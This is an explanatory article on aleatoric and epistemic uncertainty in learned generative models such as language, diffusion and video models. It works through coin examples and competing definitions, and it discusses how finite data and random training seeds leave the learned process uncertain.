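# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in learned generative models, and why a model's own spread can miss its error

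## True process, learned process and two kinds of uncertainty

A generative model is a computer program that learns a random process from examples and then produces new examples of its own. Language models produce text this way, image generators produce pictures, and some recent weather models produce sets of possible forecasts. Because the output is random, the same input can give a different result on each run. This variation mostly reflects randomness inside the process that the model has learned, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has learned the right process, and it comes from limited data, chance in training and the choices of the people who built the model. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that an answer is right, because a model that has learned the wrong process can give nearly the same wrong answer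 every time.

### From data to samples

A generative model is trained on data produced by an unknown probability distribution, the true process p*. For a weather model, p* gives the probabilities of tomorrow's weather given today's observations; for a language model, it gives the probabilities with which people continue a given text. The model's builders have only a finite set of outcomes from p*. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what it computes, written θ) until the network defines a distribution that resembles the data. This distribution is the learned process, q. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes in its opening chapter the hope that q comes close enough to the true distribution to serve as a proxy for it. After training, anyone can draw as many samples from q as they like, but these samples only make the estimate of q more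 precise and add nothing to what the original data revealed about p*.

The model error is the actual gap between q and p*. The standard measure of this gap in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p*(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p*.

KL(p*‖q) = E[log p*(x) − log q(x)]

The divergence is zero when q and p* agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if q gives no probability to something that p* can produce. Nobody can compute p*(x), but the log p*(x) term does not depend on the weights, so training can leave it out and minimize the average of −log q(x) over the dataset. This method is called maximum likelihood. On fresh data, the average loss equals the KL divergence plus the randomness of p* itself, and the loss alone does not show how much comes from each. A loss that stops falling may mean that q has nearly reached p*, or that the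 network has stopped improving while q is still far from p*.

Large language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, the network receives the beginning of a real document and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. To generate text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the preceding text comes from the corpus during training, whereas during generation the model continues its own earlier output. There can be very little data behind any one prediction. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the raw frequency of a candidate token as the number of times the preceding string plus that token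 occurs in the dataset, divided by the number of times the string occurs. For most long strings both counts are zero, and the network has to extrapolate from similar strings.

Diffusion models, which produce many of today's synthetic images, learn to remove noise. Later work builds on the method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Training adds Gaussian noise to an image at one of 1,000 levels, chosen at random, and penalises the network by the squared error in its prediction of that noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and steps down through the 1,000 levels. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and, except for the last, adds a small amount of new noise.

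Flow matching is a close relative; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both methods as learned transport from noise to data. In the simplest version, described in *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024), training picks a noise point x₀ and a data point x₁, moves a random fraction t of the way along the straight line between them, and fits the network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from that position. Many such lines pass through or near the same position, so the best prediction there is the average of all the compatible velocities (*Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, 2026). To generate a sample, the program draws one noise point and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. This path is deterministic, so all the variety in the output comes from the starting point.

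Each of these methods keeps the weights fixed during sampling. The randomness comes only from drawing tokens or noise, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about which weights are right.

### Measuring spread and judging forecasts

The spread of a learned process is how much its samples vary for the same input. One measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean. If a coin lands heads with probability p, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way up. Entropy, the average of −log of the probability of each outcome, can measure spread when outcomes have no numerical value, as with words. With logs to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

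A proper scoring rule penalizes probabilistic forecasts so that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their true beliefs. The best-known example is the log score, which is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is also the training loss of a language model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses scoring to connect the two measures of spread, variance and entropy. Variance is the forecaster's expected squared error after making the best single guess, and entropy is the forecaster's expected log score after reporting an honest belief. Both expectations are taken under the forecaster's own distribution, so they can be wrong if that distribution is wrong.

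Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, or 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Unlike computing a model's variance or entropy, checking its calibration requires real outcomes.

### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with two coins. The player knows that the first coin is fair. The player also knows that the second has either two heads or two tails, but has no idea which, and so assigns each possibility a probability of one half.

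The chance of heads on the next flip is 0.5 for both coins, and the variance is 0.25 for both. A forecaster who announces 50% on the first flip of many such coins is perfectly calibrated and gets an average log score of one bit, whichever type they are. But studying the fair coin never helps to predict it, whereas a single flip of the other coin reveals how every later flip will land.

The law of total variance makes the difference visible. Let y be the outcome and θ the process that might be at work, which here is just the coin's probability of heads. Then

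Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y|θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|θ])

The term E_θ[Var(y|θ)] is the variance of outcomes under each candidate process, averaged over the candidates. This is the aleatoric part, the randomness that would remain for someone who knew θ. The term Var_θ(E[y|θ]) is the variance of the mean outcome across candidates. This is the epistemic part, the variation due to not knowing θ.

The fair coin has one candidate, θ = 0.5. Its outcomes have variance 0.25, and because there is only one mean, the variance between means is 0. The two-faced coin has two candidates, θ = 1 and θ = 0. The outcome is certain under each, so the average variance within a candidate is 0. Their means, 1 and 0, are each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between them is 0.5² = 0.25.

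Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply this split to neural networks, with the weights in the role of θ, and set beside it a version for entropy:

H(y) = E_θ[H(y|θ)] + I(y; θ)

H(y) is the entropy of the forecast, E_θ[H(y|θ)] the average entropy under each candidate, and I(y; θ) the mutual information: how much, on average, seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about θ. One flip of the two-faced coin yields exactly the one bit needed to identify it. One flip of the fair coin teaches nothing. (Whether mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty is in dispute, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers the variance form for that reason.)

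| Quantity | Fair coin | Two-faced coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part of the entropy | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 bit |
| Probability of two heads in a row | 0.25 | 0.5 |

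The last row of the table doesn't require a formula for splitting uncertainty. Two flips of the fair coin are independent, so the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two flips of the two-faced coin always match, so the probability of two heads is 0.5 and a head followed by a tail is impossible. The unknown θ links these flips, which is visible in a joint forecast for several flips but not in a forecast for one.

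This also works when the coins are not evenly balanced. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares someone who is certain that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads with someone who thinks it has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3. Both give tails a 1/3 chance on any single flip. The first person gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, about 0.4%, while the second still gives it 1/3.

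The distinction matters for decisions. Suppose a player wants as many heads as possible from ten flips and may switch coins at any time. The fair coin yields five on average, but a player who starts with the two-faced coin, keeps it if it shows heads and otherwise switches to the fair coin can expect 7.25. Forecasts for single flips give the player no reason to choose that plan over any other. Osband and colleagues found a similar gap in trained networks. They tested seven kinds of predictor, including a plain network, on artificial problems whose true process they had built. For one label at a time, the average KL divergence from the truth was almost the same for all seven, between 0.122 and 0.130. For ten labels jointly, it ranged from 0.947 to 1.375.

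Real cases usually fall between the two coins. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes someone who has flipped an unfamiliar coin only a few times. Suppose the person considers every bias equally plausible at first, then sees five heads in ten flips. The variance of the next flip is 0.25, of which about 0.019 is epistemic. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the variance is still 0.25, but the epistemic part has shrunk nearly eightyfold, to about 0.00025. Bayesian statisticians call the distribution over candidates, given the data, a posterior. For a neural network, the candidates are settings of the weights.

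Depeweg and colleagues showed in a small experiment why it is useful to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They drew 750 points, most of them in three clusters, from a noisy curve where the amount of noise varied from place to place. The epistemic part of their network's uncertainty was largest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most, but the total uncertainty did not single out those gaps.

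### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek word for knowledge. The ideas have a long history in the study of probability, and engineers used the terms well before machine learning did. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the terms to the literature on mechanical modelling and cites a 2009 review by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen on whether the distinction matters. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) illustrates the older usage with a coin. The forecast for the next toss is purely "aleatory" if the analyst knows the coin's bias, but it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty if the analyst has only a record of past tosses. The paper also mentions nuclear waste disposal as a field where analysts had kept the two kinds separate.

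A few machine-learning researchers took up the distinction in the early 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely cited introduction, credits a 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues with using it explicitly. The terms became common after Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Researchers have since defined them in several incompatible ways.

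Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is. The network also output a variance for each pixel, which they used as the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part, they ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its estimates varied. When they trained on a quarter, a half and then all of the Make3D dataset, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.51, 0.52, 0.49). They then gave the fully trained network indoor photographs from a different dataset. The epistemic variance rose to 4.87, but the aleatoric variance fell slightly.

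### What one trained model supplies

Most generative models in use have a single setting of the weights, θ. Because θ does not vary, the epistemic term Var_θ(E[y|θ]) is zero by construction, however little data the model was trained on. The total variance is then just Var(y|θ) at the fitted θ. This is the aleatoric uncertainty of the learned process, which may differ from that of the true process.

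Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, split the variance of a single denoising step into an aleatoric and an epistemic term. Given the weights, the step's only variance comes from the noise that the sampler adds. A schedule fixes the amount of that noise in advance, so it is the same however accurate the network's prediction is at that point. Uncertainty about the weights appears only in the epistemic term, and computing that term requires more than one plausible set of weights, or at least an approximation to the posterior around the fitted one. A common way to estimate it is to train several models and compare them.

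*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) notes that an ordinary classifier's 50:50 output for an image may mean that the image is truly ambiguous or that the network has seen too little data, and the output is the same in both cases. A similar problem arises when a model is trained on single flips, one from each of many coins, where half the coins have heads on both sides and half have tails on both sides. The model correctly learns that heads come up half the time, so its spread on any one flip is right. But when it generates two flips of a new coin, it draws each one independently, as if the coin were fair, and produces two heads a quarter of the time instead of half. A single trained model's spread covers only the randomness within its learned process, and doesn't include uncertainty about whether that process matches the true one.

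## Competing definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about the fair coin and the two-faced coin divides neatly into aleatoric and epistemic parts because the player's list of candidates always includes the true process. A trained model's candidates may not include it, and then several quantities that are equal for the two coins can differ. Researchers have called nearly all of these quantities "aleatoric" or "epistemic" uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, traces much of the confusion to the work that popularized the terms, including Kendall and Gal's paper, which used each term for several mathematical quantities.

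### A machine that alternates

Suppose a machine alternates between heads and tails. Anyone who knows the pattern and the last result can predict the next one, so the true process has an entropy of 0 bits. A forecaster who hasn't noticed the pattern fits a model in which every flip is independent and lands heads with the same unknown probability. At first, the forecaster considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. These candidates have an average entropy of 0.72 bits, and the forecast that averages over them has an entropy of 1 bit. Half of the results are heads, so the posterior narrows around 0.5 as data accumulates. With unlimited data, only that candidate is left, and its entropy is 1 bit.

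| Quantity | Usual label | Value for the alternating machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of the true process, given the last flip | Aleatoric | 0 bits |
| Average spread of the candidates, before any data | Aleatoric | 0.72 bits |
| Entropy of the forecast after unlimited data | Aleatoric | 1 bit |
| Mutual information between the next flip and the unknown probability, before any data | Epistemic | 0.28 bits |
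| Actual fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited data | Epistemic | 0 bits |

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the literature uses "aleatoric" for all three quantities, often in the same discussion. They also distinguish randomness in the training data from randomness in the test data, since the two datasets may come from different sources.

The "epistemic" rows conflict as well. Unlimited data would leave the entropy of the forecast at 1 bit, where it started, even though the mutual information of 0.28 bits is supposed to measure how much uncertainty the forecaster could remove by learning the right probability. Some authors instead use the entropy of the distribution over weights, which in this example falls without limit as the posterior narrows, while the forecast stays at 50%. In neural networks, it is also common for the weights to be uncertain when the output is not,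 because many settings of the weights give identical predictions (swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the output).

With unlimited data, the forecaster is certain of the weights, but the model is still wrong by 1 bit per flip, measured by KL divergence. Researchers disagree about what to call this remaining error. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), an ICLR blog post, describes the same dispute for a straight-line model of a curved relationship. Some authors define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type still can't predict, which makes the error aleatoric. Others, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman, call the error epistemic because choosing a more flexible type of model could reduce it. A model that uses the previous flip would predict the machine perfectly, so it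 seems wrong to call the machine's behaviour random.

More data can also fail to help when the model is right. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data comes from location 0, where the results are fair coin flips independent of the hidden bit. At location 1, the result always equals the hidden bit. There is one bit of uncertainty about the result at location 1, and all of it is mutual information because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. Even a million more flips from location 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation at location 1 would eliminate it.

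Young proves that epistemic uncertainty can't both equal mutual information and be the part that vanishes with more training data, though both are standard commitments. A defender can answer that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other. This preserves the definition but changes how to read the usual evidence. When Kendall and Gal's epistemic variance fell as they added photographs from the same dataset, the drop measured only what more photographs of the same kind could remove, which excludes any part that only a different kind of photograph would remove. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data from the same source would reduce and the part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

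In practice, the boundary between these parts is gradual. In a noisy version of the example, if a small fraction of the training data comes from location 1, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one observation in 10,000 comes from location 1, a dataset of 1,000 observations barely reduces the uncertainty.

An observation can create epistemic uncertainty. Young describes two independent random bits and a sensor that reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the first bit wouldn't help predict the second, so the uncertainty about the second is entirely aleatoric. After the reading, knowing the first bit would reveal the second, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, though the total is still one bit.

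### When is epistemic uncertainty greatest?

Kirchhof and colleagues use the two-faced coin to illustrate another disagreement. The learner has ruled out every probability of heads except 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the candidates about the next outcome, it is at its maximum of one bit of mutual information. If it means the number of remaining candidates, it is close to zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many. A third school measures it by how little training data lies near the input, so it cannot be determined without knowing about the data.

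The counting view draws on *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), which sets out conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy and tests the entropy formulas against them. One condition is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information fails this test because it is only 0.28 bits for complete ignorance but 1 bit for the two-faced coin, about which the player knows a great deal.

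Another condition is that shifting a belief along the probability scale without changing its shape should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information fails this condition, because it is 0.03 bits for a belief split evenly between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.11 bits for one split evenly between 0.8 and 1.0. Variance meets it, at 0.01 in both cases. But switching to variance doesn't settle the dispute about the two-faced coin, whose epistemic variance is 0.25, still higher than the 0.083 for complete ignorance.

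Wimmer and colleagues also object to the other two entropy terms. Total entropy depends only on the average forecast, so it is one bit both for complete ignorance and for the two-faced coin. The aleatoric term averages over the learner's beliefs, and when those beliefs are poor, the average can be higher or lower than the true randomness. A completely ignorant learner gets an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits for every coin, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. A trained model's aleatoric estimate is therefore itself subject to epistemic uncertainty.

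The objection to mutual information is weaker. Someone betting on the next flip would gain far more from learning the truth about the two-faced coin than from learning the bias of an unfamiliar one, and mutual information measures that gain correctly under the log score. However, one flip identifies the two-faced coin, while no finite number of flips determines an arbitrary bias exactly. Mutual information therefore measures the value of knowing the process, while the other definition measures how much there is left to learn.

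In practice, the formulas also give estimates that are hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and co-workers tested twelve methods for estimating uncertainty and found a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in every one. Inputs that scored high on one therefore tended to score high on the other. Aleatoric estimates were also about as good as epistemic ones at flagging inputs unlike the training data, which only epistemic estimates are supposed to do.

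### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. Someone must choose an action a without knowing the outcome z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) measures how bad each combination is. The model supplies probabilities p for the outcomes. The uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under p.

h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p

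If uncertainty is measured by the expected loss of the best choice, variance and entropy are the special cases for squared error and the log score, and other losses give other measures. Suppose a fruit grower decides each evening whether to cover the trees. Covering them on a night without frost wastes $10, leaving them bare on a frosty night costs $100, and the right choice costs nothing. If the model gives a 5% chance of frost, the grower should leave the trees bare, at an expected loss of $5. If it gives a 50% chance, the grower should cover them, also at an expected loss of $5. The two forecasts are therefore equally uncertain for this grower, although their entropies are 0.29 bits and 1 bit.

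The reducible part is how much h would fall, on average, if the model learned from unlimited new data. The irreducible part is what would be left. Both parts depend on the loss, the learning method and how the data is collected, and the puzzles above have definite answers once we specify these. For the alternating machine, with the log score, the reducible part is 0 if the model treats flips as independent and 1 bit if it uses the last flip. For Young's two locations, it is 0 if the new data comes from location 0 and 1 bit if it comes from location 1. The definition doesn't require a posterior over weights, so it applies to any method that turns data into a forecast.

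Because data are limited, the paper recommends estimating the improvement from a finite batch. Before the batch is collected, the only way to guess its contents is usually to simulate it with the current model, so the estimate is only as good as that model. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simple simulations in which they could calculate everything exactly. Mutual information was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in the forecast's entropy, but a better estimate of how much information the next observation would give about the parameters. They suggest this is why it works well for choosing which examples to label next. In their comparison, it performed better than total entropy at this task, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall.

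This approach makes the definitions precise, but h still depends entirely on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a 0.1% chance of frost, the grower leaves the trees uncovered and expects to lose 10 cents. If the true chance is 50%, the average loss is $50. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat a model's uncertainty, its performance and the dispersion of the data as separate quantities, and argue that only a comparison with outside evidence can show whether the model can be trusted.

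### Randomness depends on the inputs

Suppose a weather model stores one average temperature and humidity for each square of a coarse grid. It can't represent individual shower clouds, so rain at any one weather station in the square is partly a matter of chance. If it rains at the station on 30% of afternoons with a particular set of grid values, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose finer measurements then divide these afternoons into two equal groups, one with rain 60% of the time and one with none. The average variance within the groups is (0.24 + 0)/2 = 0.12. The finer measurements have removed nearly half of the aleatoric variance, although the atmosphere is the same and the coarse forecast of 30% was already calibrated.

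*JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues more generally that a richer model can often explain what would be noise in a simpler one, but that there is a limit to this in standard quantum mechanics because some of the randomness is part of the theory itself.

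Chatbots complicate the distinction further because they can ask for more input. If a user asks which plug adapter to buy for a trip, the right answer depends on the destination. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has only the conversation so far, but epistemic if it can ask a follow-up question. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded from engineering examples that modellers choose the label and use it mainly to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

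The modeller decides whether to use coarse or fine measurements, but the frequency of rain given those measurements is a fact about the weather. A claim about the aleatoric uncertainty of the true process is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

### Noise, prompts and missing measurements

Generative models have several sources of variation, and their developers have applied the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to different ones. In diffusion models, Gupta and colleagues call the noise at each step aleatoric, but its variance can be very different from that of the finished samples.

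When the data consists of single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a sampler that adds noise at every step and a deterministic sampler produce the same distribution. In the standard training scheme, the noisy versions of this data also have variance 1 at every noise level. At a level where the schedule sets the step noise to 0.01, the exact random step multiplies the current value by √0.99 and adds noise with variance 0.01. The new variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 = 1. The deterministic sampler leaves the value unchanged, so the variance is also 1.

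Deterministic samplers also work with trained image networks and can produce nearly the same distribution as random ones. All the variety then comes from the starting noise, as in flow matching. Conversely, if a dataset contains only copies of one picture, a perfect random sampler returns that picture every time, even though it adds noise at every step but the last. Step noise helps produce the spread, but its size alone does not show how large the spread is.

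Gupta and colleagues also group the randomness of data sampling and optimization with the sampler's noise as aleatoric, even though the first two affect which process the network learns. This does little harm to their method, which holds all this randomness fixed to isolate the effect of uncertain weights. But a reader who took the label literally would classify variation from data and training as aleatoric rather than epistemic.

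For video models, the label does change what the result means. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) introduces S-QUBED, a method that measures uncertainty without access to the model's weights. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt as ten more specific prompts. For example, "a cat doing something" might become a cat licking its paws. The video model then makes ten videos from each specific prompt. S-QUBED converts the prompts and videos into vectors that represent their content and estimates the entropy of each set. It counts the entropy of the specific prompts as aleatoric, because it reflects the vagueness of the request. It counts the entropy of the videos made from each specific prompt, averaged over those prompts, as epistemic.

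The reasoning is that a model trained without lions might produce a large cat on one run and a barking animal on the next. That can happen, but the weights are the same on every run, so the variation is still the spread of one learned process. A perfect model would also produce varied videos of a cat licking its paws, with different cats, rooms and camera angles. A model can also lack information without its outputs varying. In Mei and colleagues' opening example, a request for "Jeff Einstein" produced a video of Albert Einstein. If every run showed Albert, the videos would be similar, so the "epistemic" score would be low.

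The epistemic score is somewhat related to error. Mei and colleagues tested an open video model on two datasets and compared its output with real videos. Among the prompts with the least aleatoric uncertainty, a higher epistemic score went with lower accuracy, at confidence levels of 98.3% on one dataset and 91.7% on the other. The score may therefore be a useful warning sign, but this correlation doesn't make it a measure of doubt about the model.

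The two entropies add up to the joint entropy of the video and the specific prompt, but the paper treats their sum as the entropy of the video alone. If a video model ignored the specific prompts, making them more varied would raise the sum without changing the videos.

Researchers in medical imaging and similar fields use generative models to reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, divide the signal into a part that affects the measurements and a part that doesn't. For a scanner that records only the sum of two pixels, the sum is the measurable part and the difference between the pixels is the invisible part. The variance of the invisible part, given the measurement, is the sum of intrinsic ambiguity, which would remain even if the scanner had no noise, and uncertainty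 caused by measurement noise.

Suppose the two pixels vary independently from image to image, with variances of 3 and 1, and the pixels and the scanner's noise are normally distributed. If the noise has a variance of 4, the difference between the pixels has a variance of 3.5 given the measurement. Intrinsic ambiguity accounts for 3 of this and measurement noise for 0.5. A noiseless scanner would reduce the total to 3, and only a scanner that measured something else could reduce it further.

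The formula is the law of total variance with the measurable part of the signal in place of the weights, so neither term includes uncertainty about the weights. A model could have learned these variances from the wrong kind of images and would still divide its spread into the same two terms. Guo and colleagues check for this separately by testing whether the true invisible part of the signal looks like a typical sample from the model. This test requires true signals for comparison, which a scanner in use does not supply. In a simulation with a known answer, the average ratio of the model's variance to the correct variance was 0.985.

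### Dividing uncertainty by what varies

The two-way division still has defenders. Sale and colleagues (2026), cited in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), argue that the distinction is sound and attribute its difficulties to the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues derive measures of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from an expected loss, so entropy and variance measures disagree because they come from different losses.

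There is a good case for keeping the idea while doubting the formulas. *JUCAL* defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes for a given input, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of that distribution. This definition handles most of the hard cases. Someone who knew how the alternating machine works would predict every flip, so the forecaster's remaining bit of uncertainty isn't aleatoric uncertainty of the true process. At Young's location 1, someone who knew the true distribution would know the hidden bit, so that uncertainty is epistemic even though more of the same data can't remove it. But the definition gives no way to calculate either kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows the true distribution.

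In practice, one can apply the distinction to a generative model by identifying what varies. If the weights stay fixed and only the random draws change, the variation is the spread of one learned process, whatever the developers call it. The variation among S-QUBED's videos is of this kind, as are both terms in the scanner example.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which process is right, whether or not more data of the same kind would remove it. Mutual information and the variance between candidates are attempts to estimate it, but they cover only the candidates someone has included. For the alternating machine, both shrink to zero as data accumulates, because no candidate on the forecaster's list takes account of the last flip.

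## How finite data and training leave the learned process uncertain

Unlike the forecaster with the alternating machine, a generative model can go wrong even when models of its type can represent the true process. The training data may be unrepresentative, for example, or chance events in training may lead to one set of weights rather than another. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

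- Data variation is how much the learned process would change with a different dataset of the same size.
- Training variation is how much it changes with the random seed and other chance events in training, on the same dataset. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so fixes its random choices.)
- Estimation bias is the gap between the average result of training, over many datasets and seeds, and the best process that this type of model can represent.
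- Approximation error is the gap between that best process and the true process.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that the model meets in use.

Bias is the part of the model error that remains after averaging over datasets and training runs. It consists of estimation bias and approximation error.

### Finite data

Suppose the true process is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a model estimates the mean by averaging 10 draws. The estimate varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of 1/√10, or 0.316. In about one dataset in twenty, the learned mean is off by more than 0.62. But the learned process has a variance of 1 whichever dataset it came from, so its spread doesn't show how far off its mean is.

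The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. If a model estimates the mean by averaging 10 draws, the squared distance from the true mean averages 0.1, so the divergence averages 0.05 (in natural-log units). With 1,000 draws, the divergence averages 0.0005. A hundred times as much data cuts the standard error to a tenth and the average divergence to a hundredth.

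Rare events take far more data to learn than common ones. An event with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent draws with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model that copies the observed frequencies would then never generate the event, and its KL divergence from the true process would be infinite. A neural network usually gives a little probability to outcomes outside its training data, but nothing in the data singles this event out, so the network may still almost never generate it. With probability 0.26, the event instead appears at least twice, and its observed frequency is at least double the true one. It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the event, and about 100,000 to estimate its probability with a standard error of 10% of the true value.

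A finite dataset drawn from a process with many rare outcomes usually misses some of them. If there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, a dataset of 1,000 draws misses 368 of them on average. A second dataset of the same size also misses about 368, but mostly different ones. Two models that each copied one of these datasets would differ on whether about 465 outcomes are possible, and both would wrongly assign zero probability to about 135 others. Language models have a similar problem with facts that appear once or never in their training text.

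Researchers observe data variation in real image generators by training two models on separate halves of a dataset and starting both from the same noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) did this with 300 to 30,000 images per model. With 1,000 face images or fewer, the models largely reproduced their own training images. With 3,000 or more, they produced new faces, and the two models' outputs became more alike as the datasets grew. With 30,000 small face images each, the two models' outputs were closer to each other than to the nearest training images.

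Wang and colleagues trace much of this agreement to the average image and the way pixels vary together, statistics that the two halves share. When they divided the images so that these statistics differed, the models agreed much less. Their theory also predicts that models need fewer examples to learn broad features, such as overall layout, than to learn fine detail.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found such disagreement over detail even between models trained on 100,000 faces each. They added noise to images and compared the directions in which the two networks would move each image to clean it. The directions were very similar with heavy noise, but with the lightest noise their cosine similarity was only 0.55 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), even though the cleaned images looked alike. Smaller datasets gave larger disagreements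 at every noise level. Such comparisons also include some variation from training unless the two runs share a seed.

### Chance in training

A large network has many settings of the weights with nearly the same training loss, and several parts of the training process affect which one it ends up with. Training starts from random weights. The algorithm then works through the data in small batches, usually in random order, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Diffusion and flow-matching models also draw fresh noise at every step. Someone also decides when to stop, often when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

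In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave differently in real use, and a developer who looks only at the held-out score has no reason to prefer one to another.

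Measuring how much models vary with the random seed requires many training runs, so most of the evidence on language models comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes in the open Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found highly consistent training dynamics overall, with a few outlier runs. Models that behave alike can still work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared seeds of the smallest Pythia model on ambiguous words. The models' performance developed in nearly the same way, but the most important attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) were in different layers.

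However, these models do give the next token different probabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in seed. At first the models agreed because they all gave nearly every token the same probability, and they soon agreed more closely as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, they moved sharply apart. The loss fell throughout, so each model was getting closer to the true process while moving away from the others. The larger models then slowly grew more alike, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the final disagreement was greater than before training.

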